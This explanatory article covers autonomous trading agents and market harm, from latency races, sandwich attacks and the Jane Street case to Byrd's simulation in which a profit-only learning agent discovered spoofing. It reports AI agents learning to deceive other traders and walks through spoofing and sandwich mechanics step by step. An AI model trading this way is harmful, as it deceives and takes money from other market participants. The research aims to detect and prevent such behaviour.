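# Autonomous trading agents and the harm they can do to other market participants

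## What is a trading agent, and who can lose when it wins?

A trading agent is a computer program that decides by itself what to buy and sell, and when, to pursue a goal someone has set. They trade shares, bonds, currencies and commodities on electronic exchanges, often faster than a person could follow. Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, has studied these programs for more than a decade. In *Written Testimony before the US Senate Committee on Banking*, Wellman (2023) called algorithmic trading the first widespread use of autonomous agents in a high-stakes field.

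It is hard to say how much of this trading involves artificial intelligence, because firms guard their strategies closely. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Michael Wellman*, put the share of US stock trading done by automated algorithms at over half. But that figure doesn't measure how many of the programs learn, since an automated program may only follow rules that people wrote.

### How a purchase moves a price

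Most exchanges keep an order book, a list of all standing offers to buy and sell an asset, ranked by price. Suppose the book for one company's shares holds six orders:

| Order | Side | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sell | $10.05 | 300 |
| 2 | Sell | $10.02 | 200 |
| 3 | Sell | $10.01 | 100 |
| 4 | Buy | $9.99 | 100 |
| 5 | Buy | $9.98 | 200 |
| 6 | Buy | $9.96 | 400 |

An offer to buy is a bid, and an offer to sell is an ask. The best bid is order 4, at $9.99. The best ask is order 3, at $10.01. The spread is the two-cent difference between them, and the midpoint, $10.00, is a fair summary of the share's price.

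Now a pension fund's trading agent sends an order to buy 400 shares immediately at whatever prices sellers are asking. The exchange fills it from the cheapest ask upwards: 100 shares from order 3 at $10.01, 200 from order 2 at $10.02, and the last 100 from order 1 at $10.05. The fund pays $4,010, which is $10 more than 400 shares would have cost at the midpoint. The trade also raises the best ask to $10.05, triples the spread to six cents, and moves the midpoint up to $10.02, although nothing has happened to the company.

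That rise is the trade's price impact, the change in price that the trade itself causes. Liquidity is how much a trader can buy or sell quickly without moving the price much. If order 3 had been for 5,000 shares, the fund would have paid $10.01 for every share and the quoted prices would not have moved. Price impact is a cost for most traders, so they split large orders into small ones to reduce it. A manipulator can instead move the price on purpose and try to profit from the movement.

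Orders 3 and 4 might well belong to the same firm. A market maker is a trader who stands ready to buy and sell and earns the gap between the two prices. If one customer buys 100 shares from the market maker at $10.01 and another sells it 100 at $9.99, the market maker makes $2 and holds the same number of shares as before. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) reports that high-frequency trading firms had taken over this business on most venues by the late 2000s.

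### The people on the other side

A market maker cannot tell from the order book whether an order comes from an informed trader, who knows something about the asset's value that the price does not yet show, or a noise trader, whose orders carry no information about value. A noise trader might trade because they need cash or have a hunch.

Two models from 1985, both of which Aldridge treats as foundations of the field, describe what follows. In the model of Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom, the spread compensates the market maker for losses to better-informed customers. Suppose everyone knows that a share will turn out to be worth either $10.50 or $9.50, with equal odds, and one trader in fifty already knows which. The other forty-nine, called noise traders, buy or sell at random. The market maker buys at $9.99 and sells at $10.01. When it sells to an informed buyer, the share is certain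 to be worth $10.50, so it loses 49 cents. It gains an average of one cent on each of the forty-nine noise traders, so the two-cent spread breaks even. The noise traders therefore pay for the market maker's losses to informed traders, and most never learn that they did. If one trader in ten were informed, the spread would have to be ten cents.

In Albert Kyle's model, the informed trader hides orders among those of noise traders, and the market maker sees only the total and sets the price from it. A burst of buying raises the price by using up the cheapest asks, and also because the market maker infers that somebody might know something. A trader who knows nothing can exploit that inference by buying in a way that looks informed.

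Momentum traders are especially exposed here because they buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, in effect treating a price change as news. One who saw the midpoint rise from $10.00 to $10.02 might buy after the pension fund did, even though the fund was only investing this month's contributions.

### Rules, learning and language

Trading systems come in three broad kinds. In the oldest, people write fixed rules, such as "sell if the price falls 2% below its average for the day". The program may act in situations its programmers never pictured, but somebody chose every rule in it, and an inspector could read them.

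A learning system finds its own rules, which the economist Itay Goldstein regards as the real novelty of AI trading. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, he describes programs that no longer follow the instructions of the people who deploy them and instead develop strategies by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the highest total reward. The reward is a number the program receives after each action, and in trading the natural choice is profit.

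Q-learning, the simple form that Goldstein and colleagues use in their experiments, keeps a table with one entry for every pair of situation and action. Each entry, written Q(s, a), estimates the total future payoff from taking action a in situation s. After every step the program revises one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s is the situation (the "state") in which the program acted, for example "price rising, 100 shares held", and a is the action it took, for example "buy 100 more". The reward that followed is r, and s′ is the new situation. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the program's current estimate of the best it can do from s′, considering every action a′ available there. The learning weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one new experience overrides the old estimate. The discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, sets how much later profits count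 relative to immediate ones.

Say the old entry is 5, the trade earns 8, the best entry in the new situation is 10, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.9. The bracket comes to 8 + 0.9 × 10 = 17, and the entry rises from 5 to 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 17 = 6.2. Buying in that situation now looks a little better. The program takes the action with the highest entry most of the time, but occasionally tries another at random. These random trials usually become rarer as the estimates improve.

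Other traders appear in this formula only through the reward r and the next state s′, so a dollar earned by misleading a momentum trader changes the table by the same amount as a dollar earned by forecasting well.

However, this depends on price impact, the effect of a program's own trades on prices. Developers commonly test a trading program by replaying historical prices, which stay the same whatever the program does. *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (2020) points out that a program trained this way cannot learn that moving the market is profitable, because its trades move nothing in training. A program trained in a simulated market that responds to its orders can learn this, and one that keeps learning in a real market presumably can too.

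The newest kind is the language-model agent, a large language model that can use tools, such as a brokerage account, to pursue a task over many steps. Its owner instructs it in ordinary sentences, and much of how it responds comes from its training on text rather than from a history of trading rewards. Wellman told the Senate that language models let a trading system act on more information, since it can read masses of human writing. Such a system can also write, so it could question people to draw out facts that are not public, or spread false information.

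There is very little direct evidence about any of these systems in live markets because, as Goldstein notes, there are no data on which traders use which algorithms. Researchers build simulated markets instead. Goldstein considers the results quite credible for real markets because an algorithm, unlike a human subject, does not know whether it is in a laboratory. That is a fair point about the algorithm, but the simulated market may not resemble a real one, with its thousands of competitors and its surveillance, both of which affect the strategy an algorithm learns.

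### Losing money and being harmed

An ordinary trade can leave both sides better off, as when a retired couple sells shares to pay for a new roof and a younger saver buys them for retirement. In their slides *How to Define Illegal Price Manipulation*, Kyle and Viswanathan (2009) list two ways financial markets improve welfare. Accurate prices are signals that help direct resources to where they are most useful, and liquidity makes it cheaper to pass a risk to someone willing to carry it.

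Some trades mainly move money from one party to another. In latency arbitrage, a trader profits by acting on public information microseconds before others can, and Wellman describes the profit as coming out of trades that would have happened anyway. Wellman's group found that algorithmic market makers help investors when trading is thin and the market makers compete, but can take money from them when trading is already plentiful. Informed trading also costs somebody money, as the two-cent spread showed, but it pushes the price towards what the share is worth. Losing money to a better-informed trader is therefore not, by itself, evidence that anyone did wrong.

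Market manipulation, by contrast, means trading or speaking to create a false impression of supply, demand or value. Manipulation through false statements is easy to recognise. In 2015 a bogus offer to buy the cosmetics company Avon for $8 billion appeared on the website of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. Avon's shares jumped by as much as 20%, the South China Morning Post reported, then gave up much of the gain as investors began to doubt the offer. Anyone who believed the offer and bought near the top paid an inflated price.

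Manipulation takes money from its direct victims and also damages both of the services on Kyle and Viswanathan's list. It makes the price a worse signal, and it makes trading more expensive. A market maker loses to a manipulator much as it does to an informed trader, because the manipulator has distorted the price and so knows it is wrong. If such losses become more common, market makers have to widen the spread, and the couple with the roof then pay more to sell, even though they never dealt with the manipulator.

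The line between legitimate trading and manipulation is disputed. The SEC's definition, quoted in *Autonomous Agents in Financial Markets* (Wellman, 2016), requires intentional conduct designed to deceive investors. *How to Define Illegal Price Manipulation* (Kyle and Viswanathan, 2008) would reserve the label for strategies whose user intends a scheme that undermines economic efficiency. *Legitimate Yet Manipulative* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019) proposes judging trades by the harm they do, so genuine trades could still count as manipulation if they damage the market's efficiency or integrity. US courts have not settled whether trading alone, without any lie, can be illegal manipulation, as *Stock Market Manipulation and Its Regulation* describes.

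Retail investors, people who trade their own savings, are the obvious candidates to lose. In 2020 the Taiwan Stock Exchange switched from matching orders in frequent batches to matching them continuously, which rewards speed. Liquidity and price efficiency improved for small and medium-sized companies. But faster traders took more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller stocks lost more, according to research that Aldridge summarises. This shows that a market can improve on the usual measures while a particular group in it does worse, though the evidence is about speed and market rules rather than autonomous AI.

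Pension funds are exposed because they place large orders. In the earlier example, buying 400 shares cost $10 in price impact even though nobody exploited the order. A program that detected the order in advance could buy first and sell to the fund at a higher price, and the fund's members would bear the difference. Market makers lose when someone who knows their quotes are wrong trades against them.

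The agent's own client can also lose. According to Kumar, new software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out millions of bad orders in August 2012 and cost the firm $440 million in 45 minutes, nearly four times its profit for the previous year. The loss came from a software error and did not involve machine learning.

### "Raise the value of this portfolio"

An owner who gives an agent this instruction specifies the result but not the method. Wellman and Uday Rajan, a finance professor also at Michigan, examined this problem in a 2017 article on ethical issues for autonomous trading agents. Boddington, Millican and Wooldridge introduced the article in *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that regulators already struggle to separate legitimate innovation from manipulation when people do the trading, and that an autonomous program's behaviour is harder both to predict and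 to classify as intentional.

Wellman and Rajan use the example of arbitrage, which means profiting from a difference between two prices for the same thing. If a share trades at $30 in one market and $32 in another, an agent can buy in the first, sell at once in the second and keep $2, less its trading costs. This is generally useful because buying raises the lower price and selling reduces the higher one. Arbitrage can also involve assets that are only nearly the same. In an interview for Philosophical Disquisitions' *Episode #22* (2017), the two discussed an agent that trades index securities, whose value depends on a basket of shares, and then how such an agent might manipulate the market.

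In his 2016 slides, Wellman ranked the possible behaviour of such an agent, which he named ARB-BOT, by aggressiveness. The mildest version searches for existing price gaps. A more aggressive version widens them by deliberately triggering market movements, for instance by spoofing, which means placing orders it plans to cancel so that others misread supply or demand. A still more aggressive version creates new gaps by introducing new financial instruments or deliberately fragmenting a market. The most aggressive version is "malicious subversion of markets". Kumar's 2016 profile of the project mentions hacking accounts to report false events.

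The goal is the same at every step on this scale. An agent that profits from price gaps does better when there are more of them, and its objective doesn't distinguish gaps it found from gaps it made. The steps require very different abilities, though. To widen a gap, an agent only needs to place orders and learn how they affect prices, which is possible with a Q-learning table. A program whose only actions are "buy", "sell" and "wait" can't design a security or break into an account, but it is much less clear that a language-model agent with internet access couldn't.

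In 2016 Wellman listed whether a program could learn manipulation automatically as an open question. By the time of his Senate testimony, he could report that his group had demonstrated it in research. An AI given only the goal of making a profit had learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, a published reference price that other contracts are tied to. He distinguished this from the more familiar danger that dishonest people will use AI as a tool, which he also expects. "We would be foolish not to expect to see intentional manipulation enhanced by AI", he says in *AI expert warns of algo-based market manipulation*.

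Boddington and colleagues see people's aversion to losses as a strong incentive for owners to deal with the problem, since a badly behaved trading agent can be so expensive. That incentive works for failures like Knight's, where the owner paid. But when an agent manipulates the market successfully, its owner makes money, and other people bear the losses that might have prompted a correction.

The other obvious remedy is to add "and do not manipulate" to the goal, but someone then has to express that as a quantity a program can compute. Byrd (2023), who studied whether a profit-maximising stock trader might inadvertently learn to spoof, describes the problem as behaviour for which there are examples "but no programmable definition". A penalty for every cancelled order would be simple to write, but honest market makers cancel orders all day as prices change. Under US law, spoofers differ from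 them in already intending to cancel an order when they place it, and a table of Q-values does not record intent.

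## How can a trader profit from the way a market is built?

A program can take money from other traders without forecasting anything. The rules of a market determine whose order the exchange handles first, who can see an order before it trades, and which prices depend on which others. Automated firms already profit from these rules, and researchers and regulators have estimated how much other traders lose as a result. In these cases, people run the firms and are responsible for the strategies.

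### Racing to an outdated quote

Take the market maker who offers 100 shares at $10.01. In Chicago, the price of a stock-index future (a contract on the later level of a share index) suddenly jumps, and anyone who follows both markets can work out that the share is now worth $10.06. The rest takes less than a thousandth of a second:

1. The market maker's offer is now five cents too cheap, so its program sends a message to cancel it.
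2. Nine other fast firms have seen the same jump. Each sends an order to buy 100 shares at $10.01, with an instruction to drop the order if the exchange can't fill it at once.
3. All ten messages reach the exchange within microseconds of each other, and the exchange handles them one at a time.
4. If the cancellation comes first, nobody trades. If a buy order comes first, its sender gets shares worth $10.06 for $10.01 and makes $5. The other eight buyers get nothing, and the market maker gets a notice that it was too late to cancel.

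If all ten firms are equally fast, the market maker has one chance in ten of cancelling its quote in time, so the jump costs it $4.50 on average. It loses money even though it learns the news at the same moment as everyone else, because nine other firms are racing to trade against its quote before it can cancel. In the Glosten and Milgrom model, the market maker lost money because a customer knew more than it did. In both cases, it recovers the loss through a wider spread.

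In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) blamed the exchanges' rules for this kind of latency arbitrage. When an exchange handles messages one by one, one of several identical messages must come first, and the firm that sent it makes the profit. They estimated that one version of the trade, between S&P 500 futures and a fund that tracks the same index, was worth about $75 million a year.

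Every firm therefore has a reason to buy a little more speed. Trading firms have paid for microwave links, undersea cables and space on exchange rooftops. Aldridge describes the choice as a prisoner's dilemma. If a firm stays slow while its rivals speed up, they can trade against its outdated quotes before it changes them, so all the firms pay for speed and none gets ahead.

For years the total value of these races was hard to estimate, because ordinary market data record only the orders that changed the order book and so omit firms that arrived too late. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) avoided this problem by using the London Stock Exchange's message records, which include the error notices that losers receive. The data comprised 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in 2015, covering the shares of 350 large UK companies. The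 paper counted a race when two or more participants tried to take the same quote, or one tried to take it while another tried to cancel it, and at least one succeeded and one failed. The messages had to arrive within a window that averaged about 200 microseconds.

The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the nearest loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. Races made up about 22% of trading volume in these shares, yet the average prize was only about £2. Six firms won 82% of the races. The same six did about 80% of the taking but supplied only 42% of the quotes taken, so in much of the racing they were trading against other participants' out-of-date quotes.

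The winnings averaged 0.42 basis points (hundredths of one percent) across all trading. That is 42 pence on a £10,000 trade, or £42,000 for a pension fund that trades £1 billion of shares in a year. Aquilina and colleagues think households needn't worry about this in their retirement decisions. But they also estimate that eliminating these races would reduce the cost of liquidity by 17%, a meaningful saving for large investors.

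They estimate the yearly total at about £60 million for UK shares and about $5 billion for shares worldwide. The worldwide figure ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending mainly on how close together messages must be to count as a race. It is the least certain of their estimates because it assumes that markets everywhere work as London's did for nine weeks in 2015. It also leaves out futures, bonds and currencies, which trade on electronic order books too.

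### Have fast traders made trading cheaper?

Defenders of fast trading firms usually argue that these firms made markets cheaper for everyone, and good evidence supports part of this claim. In the research that Aldridge surveys, algorithmic trading narrowed spreads and made quotes more informative. High-frequency firms also tended to trade in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary pricing errors, which makes prices more accurate.

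Aquilina and colleagues accept that the move from trading floors to computers lowered costs overall, but point out that most of the fall came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were racing over microseconds. The lower costs are an argument against bringing back the trading floor, but they don't answer Budish and colleagues, who want to keep the algorithms and change the rules they trade under. Spreads can be far narrower than they were in 1990 and still have room to fall by a sixth. Average spreads also leave out rare events such as the flash crash of May 2010, which high-frequency firms amplified but did not start.

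### Batch auctions and speed bumps

Budish and colleagues proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, held for example every tenth of a second. The exchange would collect the orders that arrive in each interval, treat them as simultaneous and fill them at a single price. In the example above, the market maker would usually have most of that tenth of a second to cancel, which is long enough for a program that reacts in microseconds. If it failed to cancel, the nine buyers would have to outbid each other for its 100 shares, which would raise the price to nearly $10.06 and remove almost all of the $5 profit.

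A speed bump is a milder change. *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (2020) describes an asymmetric kind, which delays only the orders that might hit an outdated quote, giving the market maker a tiny head start to cancel it. The US exchange IEX instead delays all incoming orders by 350 microseconds. This delays a market maker's cancellation as much as the order that would hit the quote, so the design mainly protects orders that the exchange reprices itself.

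Some theoretical work finds drawbacks to batching. In Haas and Zoican's (2016) model, batch auctions can make liquidity worse because fast firms' quotes go stale if the market clears before the firms have processed new information. Batching also makes people in a hurry wait. Partly for this reason, traders in a simulation by Aldridge did 52% better in total on an ordinary exchange than under batching.

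The evidence from real markets is only indirect. Taiwan's stock exchange cut the interval between its auctions from 25 seconds to 5 between 2010 and 2014, and overall market quality was better at the shorter interval. Its switch to continuous trading in 2020 improved liquidity. Both results count against slow auctions, but five seconds is fifty times the interval that Budish and colleagues suggested, so Taiwan's experience is a poor guide to their proposal.

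European exchanges run periodic auctions alongside continuous trading. Aldridge notes that the EU's markets regulator found that 99.9% of the orders in these auctions followed a reference price from elsewhere. Because the auctions depend on prices from a continuous market, they aren't evidence of how well a market would work without one, so the 17% saving is still a calculation. Several exchanges, including the London Metal Exchange and the Chicago Stock Exchange, have proposed speed bumps, but Aquilina and colleagues found no broad consensus on what regulators should do.

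### Sandwich trades

On some blockchain exchanges, a trader can read another person's order before it goes through and place trades on both sides of it. Many of these exchanges have no order book. Instead, a pool holds two assets, and anyone can swap one for the other at a price that a formula sets. A common formula keeps the product of the two amounts constant:

x · y = k

A pool might hold x = 1,000 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and y = 2,000,000 dollars in digital tokens. Then k is 2 billion, and a very small purchase costs y/x = $2,000 per ether. If someone spends $20,000, the pool then holds $2,020,000, so it must hold 2,000,000,000 / 2,020,000 = 990.10 ether, and the buyer receives the other 9.90.

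But the order doesn't go through immediately. It first waits in a queue, which on Ethereum is public unless the buyer takes steps to avoid it, and traders can pay for a better place in the next block of transactions. An attacker who spots the order can buy just before it and sell just after. This is a sandwich trade. Ignoring fees, it works like this:

| Step | Dollars in pool | Ether in pool | Result |
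|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2,000,000 | 1,000.00 | |
| Attacker spends $20,000 | 2,020,000 | 990.10 | Attacker gets 9.90 ether |
| Victim spends $20,000 | 2,040,000 | 980.39 | Victim gets 9.71 ether |
| Attacker sells 9.90 ether | 2,019,604 | 990.29 | Attacker gets $20,396 |

The attacker gains about $396. The victim has 0.19 ether less than without the attack, worth about $396 at the closing price, so the profit comes from the victim and the pool's owners roughly break even. A fee of 0.3% a trade, for instance, would reduce the profit by about $120.

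Buyers can limit the damage by setting the worst price they will accept. If the victim had refused anything less than 9.80 ether, the attacker could have spent only about $10,330 ahead of the order and would have made about $206. But if the limit is very tight, ordinary price movements will make the purchase fail.

Blockchains have also introduced protections, such as private channels that keep an order out of the public queue. *No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues, 2026) searched six blockchains for sandwich trades against orders with some protection of this kind, from July 2023 to June 2026. It found 28.0 million on Solana, where 8,631 bots took $383 million and kept $345 million after fees, or about $12 an attack. Ethereum, Tron and Base together added about $1 million. Arbitrum and Monad had no persistent attackers, even though their protections resemble those of Base and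 Solana.

The Solana count depends on how strictly one separates attackers from busy traders who happen to buy and sell around other people's trades. Heimbach and colleagues included a bot only if sandwiches made up at least a quarter of its trading. A 10% threshold would have given 34.9 million attacks, and a 60% threshold 15.6 million. Their total also leaves out attacks on unprotected orders. They counted about 1.8 million of these on Ethereum alone.

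Even for protected orders, their Ethereum figure is probably low. *Sandwiched and Silent* (2025) reports 2,932 attacks on private orders there in November and December 2024 alone, including 28 on one address. Victims lost about $409,000 and attackers made about $294,000, more than the $255,000 that Heimbach and colleagues found over three years. They probably found less because they counted only specialist bots.

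Tron handles orders in the order they arrive, which should stop traders from jumping ahead of each other. The attacks there appear to come from bots that see an order in the public queue and get their own to the block producer sooner. On Tron, at least, preventing traders from buying priority seems to have led to another race for speed.

### Trading shares to profit from options

The third method uses the link between two markets, and it is central to a dispute between India's market regulator, SEBI, and the US trading firm Jane Street. Fortune (2025) reported that the firm made $4.3 billion from trading in India in just over two years. SEBI says $570 million of this was unlawful.

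The dispute is mainly about options on Bank Nifty, an index of 12 Indian bank shares. A call option is the right to buy at a fixed price and gains value when the index rises, while a put option is the right to sell at a fixed price and gains value when it falls. Options close to expiry are cheap relative to the exposure they carry, so they attract many small traders. On 17 January 2024, an expiry day, turnover in Bank Nifty options was 353 times turnover in the shares, according to a SEBI calculation that counted the options as their equivalent in shares. A trader big enough to move the share prices can therefore make money in the much larger options market.

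SEBI set out its allegations in an interim order of July 2025, which the National Stock Exchange of India (NSE) circulated as *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025). By SEBI's account, Jane Street did the following that day:

1. Between 9:15 and 11:47 it bought ₹43.7 billion (about $515 million) of the bank shares and futures on them. In most of the shares it accounted for 15% to 25% of all trading. The index rose by more than 600 points in the first eight minutes.
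2. During the same period, it bought puts, which the higher index had made cheaper, and sold calls, which had become more expensive. This built up a bet on a falling index equivalent to ₹321 billion, or 7.3 times the size of its position in shares and futures.
3. From 11:49 until the close it sold practically all the shares and futures, aggressively enough to push prices down. It lost money on them and made much more on the options.

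Such a scheme would make money because the options position is much larger than the position in shares and futures. A 1% fall in the index would cost roughly ₹0.4 billion on the shares and futures and bring in roughly ₹3.2 billion on the options. According to SEBI's order, the day's profit was ₹7.35 billion.

SEBI alleges the same pattern on 15 of the 18 days it studied in detail. On the other three, it alleges Jane Street traded to influence the index's closing value, which determines what expiring options pay. Nearly all 18 days were among the firm's 30 most profitable in these options, so they don't show how often it traded this way.

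The alleged victims are smaller traders who thought the morning's rise reflected real demand. Telegraph India's *SAT halts Jane Street hearing, seeks Sebi's reply on withheld documents* cites SEBI research that found 91% of individual traders in Indian futures and options lost money in the 2025 financial year, for a total of more than ₹1 trillion. That total covers losses from every cause, so it doesn't show how much went to Jane Street.

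Jane Street denies manipulation and says it was doing conventional index arbitrage. Tiwari reports in *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing* that its lawyers also argue that bank shares sometimes moved in the opposite direction to its trades. The alleged morning trades resemble arbitrage, in that an arbitrageur who finds shares cheap relative to options buys the shares and bets against the index with options. But the two positions would normally be about the same size. If SEBI's ratio of 7.3 is right, arbitrage explains only a small part of the options position.

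Some of SEBI's other evidence is weaker than it looks. To measure Jane Street's influence, SEBI compared the price of each trade with the price of the trade before it and added up the differences. In ICICI Bank, whose shares opened at ₹994, the differences added up to a rise of ₹1,653 for Jane Street's morning purchases and a fall of ₹1,659 for everyone else's trades. Neither number is a realistic estimate of how far anyone moved the share price. A trader who keeps buying at the asking price will always score highly on this measure, because each purchase lifts the last traded price from the bid to the ask and the next sale brings it down again. The figures are good evidence that Jane Street bought aggressively, but they don't show where the index would have been without its purchases.

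Jane Street also points to two earlier reviews, one by NSE in November 2024 and one by SEBI's surveillance department a month later. Mint's *SAT to pass order in Jane Street 'manipulation' case on 21 October* reports that both found no proof that the firm had influenced the index to benefit its options. SEBI says that Jane Street kept running very large options positions in May 2025, after NSE warned it in February to stop.

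SEBI barred Jane Street from trading in July 2025 and lifted the ban later that month, after the firm put the disputed money in escrow. Since then the two sides have mostly argued about whether Jane Street should get more of SEBI's records, including detailed order logs. The firm took its request to the Securities Appellate Tribunal, where SEBI's lawyer said in October 2026 that the regulator would probably withdraw the order if the firm could show that it had not manipulated the market. Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* reports that the tribunal then reserved its decision on the records. By early December no ruling had been reported, and whether Jane Street manipulated the index was still undecided.

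In September 2026, SEBI also acted against two related Indian firms that it accuses of distorting prices with futures trades to profit from options on smaller companies, according to The New Indian Express's *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026).

### Legal, disputed and banned

Latency arbitrage is generally legal. It relies on public information and genuine orders, and the debate is about whether exchanges should keep the rules that reward it.

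The legal status of sandwich trades is less settled. A stockbroker who trades ahead of a client's order breaks the law, but a sandwich attacker usually has no client and may have read the order in a public queue. Some private operators have set their own rules. According to Heimbach and colleagues, Ethereum services that let traders bid to act on pending orders reject sandwich bids, whatever the amount.

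Moving an index to profit from options on it is market manipulation, which India bans. The dispute over Jane Street's trading there is about what the firm did and why, and intent often matters in such cases.

A learning agent's reward doesn't reflect any of this, because the £2 from a race and the $396 from a sandwich enter the Q-learning formula only as amounts of money.

The alleged Jane Street method starts with a loss, but the formula also includes later profits. Suppose that buying shares to lift an index loses 1, that the best action afterwards is worth 10 because of the options, and that the discount factor γ is 0.9. The purchase is then worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, while doing nothing is worth 0. An agent could learn to prefer the purchase by trial and error, as long as its reward covers both markets and its trades move prices while it is learning.

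## Can a program that seeks only profit learn to deceive other traders?

A program that seeks only profit can learn to deceive other traders in simulated markets. Researchers have built such programs and found that the best strategy available to them was to mislead other traders, through orders or through words. All of these results come from simulations and mathematical models. How far they apply to real markets depends largely on which actions the researchers let the program take and how easy they made the other traders to fool.

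### How spoofing makes money

Spoofing exploits traders who use the order book to predict prices. For example, a share might have a best bid of $9.99 and a best ask of $10.01.

1. The spoofer buys 100 shares at $10.01.
2. It places an order to buy 5,000 shares at $9.98. Anyone who wants to sell trades with the best bid first, so this order probably won't fill straight away.
3. Programs that read the book see far more shares wanted than offered. They expect the price to rise and raise their own bids, say to $10.04.
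4. As the best bid climbs, the spoofer keeps cancelling its large order and placing it again at a higher price, always just below the best bid.
5. It sells its 100 shares at $10.04, makes $3, and cancels the large order.

The buyer has paid $10.04 because of demand that never existed. The spoofer also takes a risk. If a big seller arrives before step 5, the spoofer may have to buy 5,000 shares at $10.03. If the price then falls back to $10.00, it loses $150, fifty times the profit from a successful spoof.

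Everything depends on step 3. A trader who relies on a private estimate of what the share is worth, and never looks at the book, won't react to the large order at all. But many real traders do seem to watch the book. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2023), in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, measured its tilt on the US exchange Nasdaq in April 2023 as

tilt = (B − A) / (B + A)

where B is the number of shares wanted at the best bid and A the number offered at the best ask. They called the book buy-heavy when the tilt was above 1/3 and sell-heavy when it was below −1/3. In Apple shares, orders to buy immediately arrived almost nine times as often when the book was buy-heavy as when it was sell-heavy. Those orders were smaller on average, but they still added up to nearly four times as many shares.

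People have made money from spoofing in real markets. In *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022), David Byrd, a computer scientist at Bowdoin College, cites evidence of widespread spoofing on the Korea Exchange. In 2020, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission filed and resolved 16 spoofing cases, one of which ended in a record $920 million settlement.

### A program that found spoofing by trial and error

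Byrd wanted to know whether a program would arrive at the same strategy without being shown how. The simulated market had 500 random traders, who bid and offered around a private valuation, and 500 value traders, who bought when the price was below their own valuation and sold when it was above. It also had ten fast traders, who predicted short-term price moves from the order book, so a false order could directly mislead only them.

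Byrd first put in a hand-written spoofer to check that spoofing paid in this market. It did. A Q-learning program then took the spoofer's place. It received seven yes-or-no facts about its situation:

- whether it held shares
- whether it had bought them at a good price
- whether shares were cheap now
- whether selling would reach its profit target
- whether selling would exceed its loss limit
- whether it had unfilled orders
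- whether the market had moved since it placed them

The program could buy immediately, offer to buy slightly below the current price, sell everything, cancel its open orders, cancel them and place a new offer to buy, or do nothing. Its reward was the profit or loss on each completed position, minus a small charge for every message it sent to the exchange.

Seven yes-or-no facts make at most 128 situations, so this program's table needs no more than 768 entries. None of the seven facts describes what other traders believe. As in the earlier example of buying shares to lift an index, the Q-learning formula can credit an unprofitable first step for the profitable sale that often follows. Here, that first step is the large offer to buy.

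After ten simulated days of training, the program was spoofing. A separate recogniser, which scores recent behaviour from 0 (nothing like spoofing) to 1 (certainly spoofing), gave it an average of 0.755. Byrd also trained a restricted version that could only buy immediately, sell or wait, and it made a modest profit and scored almost zero.

The table gives the average profit per trader per simulated day. The unrestricted program here used offers of 2,500 shares. The last two rows show Byrd's remedies.

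| Program in the market | Its own profit | Fastest fast trader | Each other fast trader | Each value trader | Each random trader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | $405 | $2,123 | −$1,776 | −$32 | $59 |
| Unrestricted | $61,764 | −$214,718 | −$756,587 | $3,413 | $10,510 |
| With scaled rewards | $19,987 | −$10,882 | −$86,130 | $263 | $1,268 |
| With reranked actions | $21,871 | −$12,070 | −$83,964 | $227 | $1,263 |

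The fast traders lost heavily, while the value traders and random traders gained. Byrd suggests that the fast traders had been exploiting those two groups and no longer could, but the averages don't fit that explanation very well. In the market with the restricted program, nine of the ten fast traders were already losing money on average, and the random traders were already slightly ahead. It seems more likely that the misled fast traders traded at bad prices with whoever was on the other side, usually one of the thousand traders who ignored the order book.

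Together, the ten fast traders lost about $7 million a day, and the program kept less than 1% of it. A manipulator's profit can therefore be a poor measure of the harm it does. The program made about $121,000 a day with offers of 1,500 shares, twice as much as with offers of 2,500, but the larger offers cost the fast traders more.

Spoofing also caused the program rare but catastrophic losses. Byrd thinks they probably came from large offers that were filled by accident.

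### Scaling down suspicious profits

Byrd's remedy uses the recogniser during training. To build the recogniser, Byrd recorded 2.6 million sequences of 20 actions from the simulated market, about 3% of them from the hand-written spoofer, and trained a neural network to tell the spoofer's sequences from the rest. The network's input showed only whether each action was an order or a cancellation, and whether it concerned buying or selling. On sequences held back for testing, the network missed one of about 17,000 spoofing examples and raised 36 false alarms.

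The recogniser's score, Θ, then scales the reward for any profitable sale:

r′ = r × (1 − Θ)

Suppose a sale makes $3 after a series of actions that the recogniser scores at 0.9. The program receives a reward of only 0.30, so an honest sale that makes $1 brings a higher reward. The firm still keeps the full $3, because the score changes only the reward the program learns from.

This reduced the average spoofing score from 0.755 to 0.072 and profit by about two-thirds. A second method, action reranking, did not change the reward. Before each move, it added each possible action to the program's recent history, used the recogniser to score the result, and made suspicious actions less likely. The score fell further, to 0.043, and the profit was slightly higher. Both methods also eliminated the catastrophic losses, which gives firms their own reason to use them.

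Byrd concludes that the guided programs earned good profits without learning to spoof, but this is doubtful. They still earned around 50 times as much as the restricted program, and most of the fast traders still lost about $85,000 a day each, compared with under $2,000 in the restricted program's market. With scaled rewards, the spoofing score fell by 90% and those traders' losses by 89%. A program that spoofed about a tenth as often could produce similar figures, as could one that misled the fast traders in a way the recogniser didn't detect. The averages can't distinguish these possibilities from honest trading, but the fast traders lost heavily whichever is true.

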